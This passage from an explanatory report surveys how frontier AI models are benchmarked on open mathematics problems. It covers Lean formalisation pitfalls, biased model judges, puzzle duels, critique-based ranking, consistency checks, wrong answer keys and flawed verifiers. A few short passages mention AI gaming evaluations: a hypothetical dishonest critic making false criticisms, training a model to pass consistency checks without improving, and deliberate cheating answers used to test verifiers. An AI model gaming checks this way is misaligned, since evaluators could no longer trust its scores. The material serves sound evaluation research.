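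Two successes against none is weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the other models. If two equally capable models had shared two successes at random, both would have gone to Astra about a quarter of the time. Further attempts make luck a less likely explanation for Astra's results. Adamczewski and Bloom ran the model again with varying budgets and settings, and it eventually resolved five conjectures:

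| Problem | Question, simplified | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all selections from n numbers have different totals, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if its finite pieces are as close as one likes to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
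| 126 | As a set of n numbers grows, must the primes dividing its pairwise sums outnumber any multiple of log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does every graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 links on n points contain every tree with k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth exponent for some forbidden two-colourable graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its official 3% score was not luck. It solved problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts, so a single attempt per problem will miss some problems a model can solve. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

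### The price of using Lean

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who carelessly writes "a − b + b = a" has stated something false, because 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A model could then get full marks for disproving the faulty statement without resolving the intended conjecture.

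Valid formal proofs sometimes address wrongly stated problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers have put their own AI agents to work on open problems since late November 2026. The site soon reported 2,616 solutions checked in Lean, but its records include valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. Leech and colleagues raised a similar concern about OpenAI's October results. Of those results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

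OEIS Open's conjectures are less exposed to this risk because most involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. People reviewed all 44 that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved and found no mistranslations. This is reassuring because a faulty statement is often easier to resolve than the real one, so it should turn up early among the solutions. However, Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program, which rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first program had run out of resources to check, so the score fell only from 147 to 144.

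Fifty of the statements in FrontierMath Erdős came from an existing public collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and says that Epoch was seeking further expert review.

A model must also turn its argument into code, which can take more work than finding the argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep earlier theorem, but Lean's library did not contain that theorem, so the formal version had to prove it from scratch. On such a problem, a model with a $300 budget could have the right idea but score zero because it ran out of money before finishing the code.

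The scores therefore mix mathematical ability with skill at writing Lean, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that theirs may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI did not use Lean in FrontierMath: Open Problems. It also wanted to include problems that are hard to state in Lean. Neither design covers all of mathematics, but Lean covers much more, because a problem only has to be stated using the available definitions.

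The format also misses some useful results. If a model showed that a conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about whole numbers, mathematicians might accept that as the best answer available for now, but the benchmark would give it no credit because the model had neither proved nor disproved the original statement.

### Having someone read the proof

A benchmark can avoid these drawbacks by having a person or a model read proofs written in ordinary prose. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, and used four language models to grade the solutions without reference answers. Each model graded whether a submission solved the problem or made partial progress, and how important that progress was.

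GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 14.0%, but the judges disagreed about how many problems it had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 15 as solved, Kimi K3 marked 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max marked nine each.

Sol scored the two OpenAI models, Astra and itself, higher than any other judge did, and the other five models lower. For example, it credited Qwen3.8-Max with two solutions, where the other judges found six or seven. Sol may be better at spotting errors in the other models' work, or it may favour arguments that resemble its own. The scores are consistent with both explanations. All four judges nonetheless agreed that Astra was the best.

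First Proof relies on human readers and uses problems whose solutions only the contributors know. The mathematicians who run it, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, began with ten questions from their own unpublished research, as The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports. The contributors had already found short proofs and kept them offline. The organisers therefore knew that every problem was solvable and roughly how hard it was, which they could not know for truly open problems.

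In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, with two or three referees on each. Seven of the problems received at least one passing grade across the four systems, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. Referees could ask for revisions to a flawed proof, and they considered originality and clarity as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this work has to be repeated for every new system, and that ten problems of this kind may no longer be hard enough.

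### Close to zero, then a jump

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Wang and colleagues used their own judgement to sort HorizonMath's open problems into three levels of difficulty, and the results so far fit reasonably well. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems, all at the lowest level, and Sol solved three more, all one level up. But the lowest level, for problems the team thought could probably be solved with known techniques, also includes the three Latin squares, which may not exist.

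A problem's age is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962, and Astra's proof of it is short. Other old problems are easy but remain open because nobody has seriously tried them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's view that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Some had already been solved, and somebody found the solution in an old paper after an AI system "solved" them.

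Importance can be just as hard to judge beforehand. The first problem that AI solved on FrontierMath: Open Problems was a conjecture from a 2019 paper. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* quotes the problem's proposer, who expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch AI later dropped the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

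A benchmark of unsolved problems may provide little information for a long time, and then its scores may change quickly. A score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, so four models that all score zero may differ considerably. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 hand-picked conjectures, or 25%, by October 29. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them.

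That 25% includes anyone's solution, at any cost, and OpenAI's model was not working under Epoch AI's limits, so the figure isn't a benchmark score. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Some of the solutions might therefore have fitted the $300 budget, but probably not if the model also had to write the proof in Lean. Still, anyone who took the September scores as a sign that such problems would remain unsolved for long would have been wrong within weeks.

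Once a solution is public, a later model may have seen it in training, so the item no longer tests discovery. FrontierMath: Open Problems retires solved problems, so it reports no percentage scores. FrontierMath Erdős keeps them for now because no model Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published training cutoff after June 2026. For newer models, it proposes removing every conjecture solved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

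This prevents leaks but makes scores hard to compare over time. If a new model could solve 15 of the 17 conjectures already resolved and five of the other 51, it would score 29% on the original set but only 10% on the remaining one. Earlier models would fare even worse. Astra would score zero on the other 51, because both of the conjectures it resolved in its official run are among the 17. A new model that solved just one of the 51 would therefore appear to have overtaken it.

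The original selection had a milder form of the same bias. People had been trying AI systems on Erdős problems for more than a year before Bloom made his list, and any problem they had solved was no longer available to choose. That earlier filtering partly explains why the older models scored zero.

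## Can models be compared when no verifier can settle the answer?

Even a benchmark of unsolved problems needs a program or a mathematician able to recognise a right answer. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to explain what happens when evaluators become weaker than the systems they evaluate. In 1970 the best programs could win some tournaments but were much weaker than grandmasters, so for decades grandmasters could have measured progress by marking the programs' moves. By the late 1990s, though, the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won games, and about ten years later every engine was better than the best human, so a grandmaster's marks meant very little.

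Chess engines came to be compared by playing each other. The rules determine the winner even if nobody watching understands the moves, and the test gets harder whenever a better engine joins. These games also showed that engines took about a decade to become much stronger than people after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Most fields have no such contest. Medicine, for example, has no rules for deciding which of two doctors wins. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. If the system is scored against human labels, this detection counts as a mistake, so its score falls because it is better than the people who labeled the scan. A diagnosis a year later would prove it right, but only if somebody went back to check. Treatment advice is even harder to evaluate, because doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them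 and never learn whether it would have worked.

### Turning wins into ratings

Chess players and engines have Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two numbers. If A's rating is E_A and B's is E_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance. The formula is a version of the 1952 **Bradley-Terry model**, in which every competitor has a strength and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two strengths. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the results, usually counting a draw as half a win. Chatbot Arena fits its ratings to people's votes in the same way.

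Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so ratings can't measure how good the whole field is. They also can't measure how far ahead a competitor is if it wins every game, because a lead of 5,000 points then fits the results at least as well as a lead of 1,000.

### Models that set each other puzzles

In 1535 the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia held a contest of this kind, in which each left thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all thirty he was given, and Fior solved none. Two benchmarks from 2026 apply the idea to language models.

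*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses puzzles that a program can check. Each puzzle is a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false", and the solver must find an input that makes it return "true". For example, the code might test whether a number's square ends in 444, and 38 would pass. The model that proposes a puzzle must also supply a working answer. If that answer fails, the opponent scores. If it works and the opponent's doesn't, the proposer scores. If both work, the round is a draw.

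Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each, for about $2,400. Proposers got their own puzzles wrong 28.2% of the time, and opponents solved another 55.6%, leaving only about one puzzle in six that the proposer solved and the opponent didn't. GPT-5.4 was by far the best proposer, with a success rate of 60.4%. It finished with a rating of 1746, against 1445 for GPT-5.5 in second place, which implies it would win about 85% of their decisive duels.

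GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are close on most other tests, and Henniger and Poesia take the gap between them in duels as a sign that duels separate leading models better. But GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6%, so nearly all of the gap comes from setting puzzles. Almost half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing, and hash and cipher puzzles were among the hardest in the tournament. Hashing lets a proposer plant an answer that even a far better solver might not find. Most of the puzzles were not like this. Either the opponent or the proposer working without its notes solved 95% of the valid ones, but the remaining 5% make up over a fifth of the valid puzzles that opponents failed to solve.

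In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and attempt the problems written by the others. They treat each attempt as a game between a solver and a problem, so problems get ratings too, and a model's rating as an author is the average rating of its problems. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model other than their author, so they can't distinguish between solvers. But the pool became harder as better models joined. At least one of the previous top three solvers failed to solve 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other models.

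GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author. Gemini came first overall because the two roles count equally. If solving counted for three-quarters of the total, GPT-5.4 would lead.

These problems have no checking code. A program compares each answer with the author's, and if any solver disagrees, GPT-5.4 decides whether the problem is sound and which answer is right. GPT-5.4 is also one of the solvers being rated, and has the highest rating. When Xu and colleagues repeated the judging with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 414 problems, the two judges agreed on which problems to keep 97.5% of the time and almost always chose the same answer. That makes favouritism less likely, but comparing the judges can't reveal mistakes they share. If the author and all the solvers give the same wrong answer, no judge reviews the problem.

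### Judging one alleged mistake

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, ask less of the judge. In their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the judge never has to decide whether a whole answer is right, only whether a particular criticism of it is valid. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and in its author's answer. If a judge upholds even one criticism, the question is dropped.
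3. A rival model answers the question, and loses if it gives up.
4. The author either accepts the rival's answer or points to a specific fault, such as a false step, a counterexample or a gap that makes the argument impossible to check.
5. The two models may debate the criticism for up to five turns each. The other models then vote on it, and a person decides if they are not unanimous.

The rival wins if its answer survives the criticism. In one case, a model's answer about infinite-dimensional spaces called the Hilbert-Schmidt norm the trace norm, which is a different measure of an operator's size. The critic pointed out the mistake, and the model admitted it. A judge could confirm the error by looking up the two definitions, but GPT-3.5 voted against the criticism even though its explanation called the criticism valid.

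To rank the models, Marro and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry formula in which the opponent is a question:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)).

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's strength at setting questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average. If β = 2, α = 0.7 and δ = 0.3, then β − α − δ = 1 and the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. A difference of 1 on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

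Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested on questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Of the 1,897 results that counted, the answering model won 1,226. The models' rankings as answerers correlated with their rankings on three mathematics competitions, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.85.

Those correlations are good evidence that the method can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-4o, but weak evidence that it can rank models of similar ability. Four of the models scored above 80% on every competition, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that put the stronger four above the weaker four and ordered each group at random would get a correlation of 0.76 on average.

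Replacing the human judge with a weaker model barely changed the ranking of the answering models. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the ranking was identical, and with GPT-4o, two neighbouring models changed places.

### Does this carry over to superhuman models?

On the project's website, Marro and colleagues suggest that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models. The experiment gives this only modest support, because the final judge had little to do. People ruled on just 44 criticisms of answers in the main run, so a judge that got every one of them wrong would have changed about 2% of the results. (They also ruled on 17 claims about questions or authors' own answers.)

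A model could also score well as a judge without reading the criticisms. When the panel of models was unanimous, it upheld 566 of 576 criticisms of answers, so a judge that approved every criticism would have agreed with the panel in 98% of those cases. A fairer test would include many plausible but false criticisms, which a dishonest critic would have good reason to produce.

GPT-3.5 also had capable critics, such as GPT-5.2, to find the mistakes, and the questions were mostly on established graduate-level mathematics. If a new model is far better than all its rivals, they may not notice its mistakes, and the judge will never hear of those mistakes. In the debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest opponent can provably find the faulty step, but there is no such guarantee for a language model.

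An answer can therefore survive criticism and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues say this explicitly, and they looked for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was over 14% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that the method improves as models do. They may be right, but this test would miss a mistake that two strong models share, because their answers wouldn't contradict each other.

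The pool of models also limits how hard the questions can be. A question enters the benchmark only if the answer given by the model that wrote it survives, and no model answers its own questions. The best model therefore faces only questions that at least one other model can answer, unless the model that wrote a question built it around an answer it couldn't have found by solving it. The method could show that a new model is better than its rivals, but not by how much once the new model answers nearly everything they can ask.

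A judge can often confirm an error in mathematics or programming from a short extract, because a counterexample or a failed test is enough. This is not possible in every subject, since a policy recommendation may be poor without containing any single false step.

### Looking for contradictions

An examiner who can't tell whether any one answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through has at least one probability wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method. They choose questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule, and check whether a model's answers break it.

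Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If no pawns are on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

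A novice could see that these scores conflict without knowing which is wrong. More computation helped only gradually. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a score, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions can leave many failures undetected.

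GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. The chances that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, but GPT-4's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of such pairs. It did worse on Bayes' rule, which requires the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B multiplied by the chance of A given B. It broke this rule badly in 58.8% of cases.

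A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them. If a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, a gambler can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. The paper's measure uses a more complex betting rule, which treats the same gap as a larger contradiction when the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

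This common scale let Paleka and colleagues combine ten kinds of check and compare them with forecasting accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. Models that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions. The correlations for individual checks varied widely, and a check on conditional forecasts had the highest, at 0.92 and 0.71. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where more consistent models tended to be slightly worse forecasters.

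Consistency is also easy to achieve without accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, but it never contradicts itself on opposites or rephrased questions. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the model became more consistent on that kind, but neither its consistency on other kinds nor its accuracy reliably improved. So a model that contradicts itself has made an error, but a developer could train a model to score higher on the checks without making it a better forecaster.

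The newest models in that study date from 2024, and one of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, failed the check on opposites more than half the time. The team also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by the end of 2028. Anyone can use them to test a current model's consistency now and its accuracy in 2028.

### How much can a weaker judge save?

Many evaluations use a language model to mark the answers because experts are expensive. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how this can fail when the model under test is better than the judge. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 84% of a set of yes-no questions. Models A and B are also right on all of those, plus another 4% and 10% of the set respectively. The judge marks a model wrong when it corrects one of the judge's mistakes and right when it repeats one. So A, whose true score is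 88%, gets 96%, and B, whose true score is 94%, gets 90%. The better model comes second, as Manheim's cancer detector would.

A few expert marks can correct this bias. Suppose the judge approves 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts mark a random 200 of them and approve 75%, while the judge approved 82% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate was seven points too high on the sample, so we subtract seven points from 80% to get a corrected score of 73%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but it is uncertain because the correction uses only 200 answers.

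The judge's marks reduce this uncertainty only if they follow the experts' marks closely. Dorner and colleagues proved that with a correlation of ρ between the two, the judge can reduce the number of expert marks needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert marks needed, even if it marks millions of answers.

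For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge rejects all of its wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. The judge then agrees with the experts 90% of the time, ρ² is 0.44, and 1,000 expert marks are worth 1,800. A judge that approved every answer would also agree 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of expert marks needed. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful.

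The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Both the experts and the judge mark each answer simply as right or wrong.
- The experts mark a random sample, chosen without regard to which questions are difficult.
- The corrected score must be right on average, and the correction uses nothing about the individual questions.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

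Relaxing the first condition changes little, since a similar limit holds for the standard method of correction when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Choosing the experts' sample more carefully might reduce their work somewhat further, though experiments suggest it rarely makes a large difference for leading models.

The last condition matters most, because the limit is much looser when checking is far easier than answering. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could make each expert mark as useful as up to 20 without the judge. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with right-or-wrong marks, a judge could more than halve the number of expert marks needed only when a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

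Critique-Resilient Benchmarking depends on checking an answer being easier than producing one, which was true for weak models. According to GPT-5.4, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of the verdicts GPT-3.5 gave as a critic. The comparison reverses for the strongest models, since the best one answered 99% correctly and no critic's agreement rate was above 96%. If those critics were equally reliable on the best model's answers, they would make more mistakes than that model, and could at best halve the number of expert marks needed.

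## What do wrong answer keys and faulty verifiers do to scores?

Programs that mark answers also make mistakes, and they repeat them on every model they test. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a disputed test of AI reasoning. Some of its puzzles had no solution, and the marking program counted every attempt at them as a failure.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. They chose four:

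- In Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that BeyondBench also uses, n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.
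- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

The models had to write out every move without running code. A simulator checked the moves in order, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. The team tested reasoning models, which write at length before answering, and standard versions of the Claude and DeepSeek models. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

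On small puzzles, the standard models did about as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The reasoning models also began to write less as they neared that size, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

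### A river that nobody can cross

The boat in River Crossing had two seats for puzzles with up to three pairs and three seats for larger ones. Five pairs can cross in a three-seat boat, but six or more can't. The original experiments included these impossible sizes, so a model that correctly answered that the puzzle had no solution would have scored zero.

A simple program could have caught the mistake. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. A computer can explore all of them in less than a second and confirm that no legal sequence of crossings gets everyone over. But on a benchmark of unsolved problems, perhaps nobody can tell which items are impossible.

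The revised version of the Apple paper omits puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that these need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle. They argue that their main finding survives because the models mostly failed from three pairs up, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. That is a reasonable defence of the reported collapse, but the original scores above five pairs still did not measure the models' ability to solve the puzzle.

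### Did the models run out of room?

The argument about Tower of Hanoi is harder to settle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so answers soon become very long. The table assumes 10 tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect answer if each move independently has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
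| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | none: exceeds 64,000 tokens |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | none: exceeds 64,000 tokens |

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to Apple, was written mostly by Claude Opus. It pointed out the impossible crossings and blamed the Hanoi failures on the token limit. The first version assumed that a model had to write out its list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models began to fail.

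Readers objected that the models write the full list only once. Lawsen accepted this in the corrected version and calculated that 12 or 13 disks would fit within the limit, though the table shows that only 12 do. Most models collapsed before nine disks, so the limit itself can't have stopped them. Lawsen then argued that the models cut their answers short by choice, and cited one that had described the pattern and stopped to avoid making its answer too long.

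Lawsen, who wrote the comment, later called it a joke filled with errors and was alarmed by how widely it spread, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire". Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cites the joke as a reason to dismiss the rebuttal and considers Apple's conclusion basically correct. But the comment was right that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat.

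Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and offered better evidence against the token limit as the explanation for the failures, showing that the models made mistakes long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023.

Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse. In the table, a model that gets 99% of its moves right at every puzzle size solves most five-disk puzzles but fails nearly all eight-disk ones. A constant slip rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, which suggests a rate well below 1%. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzles grew, perhaps because it was less careful when an answer was going to be very long. Slips at this rate also wouldn't explain failures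 on an 11-move river crossing.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle, and nearly all of the few attempts succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues instead put the algorithm in the prompt and asked the models to follow it by hand, but accuracy did not improve. Together, these results suggest that the models knew the method but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves.

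People disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning. Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR, quoted in The Decoder, considers it good judgement to look for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses code to a student who uses software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test understanding. Either view is defensible, but a single "reasoning" score doesn't distinguish between not knowing a method and making a mistake while carrying it out.

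### Only the solvable crossings

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, even though each answer was short. This is good evidence that output length wasn't the only problem. Occasional slips could still explain the failures, because the model had to get all 255 moves right.

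They also had two copies of the model take turns. This went worse, with failures starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

On River Crossing, the researchers tested only solvable puzzles, ten times each. Gemini reliably solved the largest, which had 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This counts against Apple's result less than it seems to, because the puzzle is easy at any size with a four-seat boat. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats until all have crossed. Each actor is always with their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings and almost no planning.

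Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work. Adding pairs therefore made the puzzles in Apple's test go from easy to hard to impossible, while a fourth seat would have made them all easy. The number of pairs alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results don't show where current models would fail. Newer models can still lose points for running out of tokens, as GPT-5.5 did on Pati and colleagues' constraint puzzles in spring 2026. Tower of Hanoi is no longer a test when models may use code, because a program of a few lines can print the moves.

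### What a 5% error rate does

If a share e of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, because its answers won't match the wrong keys. For example, if 5% of the keys are wrong, the model scores 95%.

For other models, the score also depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the key:

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here a is the model's accuracy on the items with correct keys, and m is the share of faulty items on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. With e at 5%, four models might score as follows:

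| Model | a | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| B: wrong on 1% of sound items | 99% | 0% | 94.1% |
| C: wrong on 2% of sound items | 98% | 0% | 93.1% |
| D: makes most of the key's mistakes | 100% | 80% | 99.0% |

Model C makes twice as many mistakes as B on the sound items, but it appears to make only about 16% more. Model D is wrong on 4% of the questions and still scores four points higher than the perfect model. This could happen if D or a closely related model had written the answer key, or if D had been trained on the answers. A score above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign, as with the 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

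A longer test doesn't help. On 1,000 items with 50 wrong keys, two models that do equally well on the 950 correctly keyed items could still score up to five points apart because of the other 50. The problem is much less serious in the middle of the scale. Models that get 50% and 60% of the correctly keyed items right would score 47.5% and 57% if they never matched a wrong key, so their order would still be clear.

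Removing easy items raises the share of items with wrong keys. Suppose a benchmark has 950 sound items and 50 with wrong keys, and a model solves 90% of the sound items but is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. If the benchmark's maker keeps only the items this model failed, 95 sound items and 50 faulty ones remain. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%, and a perfect model would score 66%.

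### How often are keys wrong?

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write roughly 16,700 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Other models then attempted the questions, and automatic checks removed those that seemed ambiguous, badly formed or wrongly keyed. The checks removed 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions and 14.1% of those by a Qwen3 model. The rates for the other four main question-writing models fell in between.

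Two people also reviewed a sample of the questions. Of the 146 that both rated, at least one reviewer marked five (3.4%) as fatally flawed. The reviewers agreed on 97.3% of the questions, mostly by passing them, but both rejected only one of the five flagged questions. Because the sample was small, a rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 8% would fit the result. The 5% in the example above is therefore realistic for questions written by models, but 3.4% is not a fixed rate for such questions.

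Models whose questions failed the checks more often also tended to write questions that separated strong models from weak ones less well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that many seemingly hard question sets are hard because their questions are ambiguous or their answer keys are unreliable.

### Verifiers that are too strict or too lenient

A verifier that rejects valid answers lowers scores, and one that accepts invalid answers raises them.

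*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as making the right software calls, changing a customer's records or fixing a bug. Each model saw the task but not the 4,993 test answers, which included unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid answers and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra scored best overall, but its verifiers failed to accept 33% of valid answers and failed to reject 5% of invalid ones.

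Most of the wrongly rejected answers came from verifiers that rejected everything. In one bank task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of the operations an agent could use but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid test answers used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tested its verifier on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the query, and the model never confirmed that any complete solution would pass.

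A verifier that rejects every answer distorts scores in the same way as an unsolvable river-crossing puzzle. Every model scores zero on the item, so the ranking stays the same, but the task looks much harder than it is. The verifier also looks secure, because it rejects every attempt to cheat.

Official verifiers, which come with published benchmarks, seem more likely to err in the other direction. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by making small changes to each task's reference solution. Some changes were harmless, such as an extra look-up, and the verifier should have accepted them. Others broke the solution by removing a step or altering a detail.

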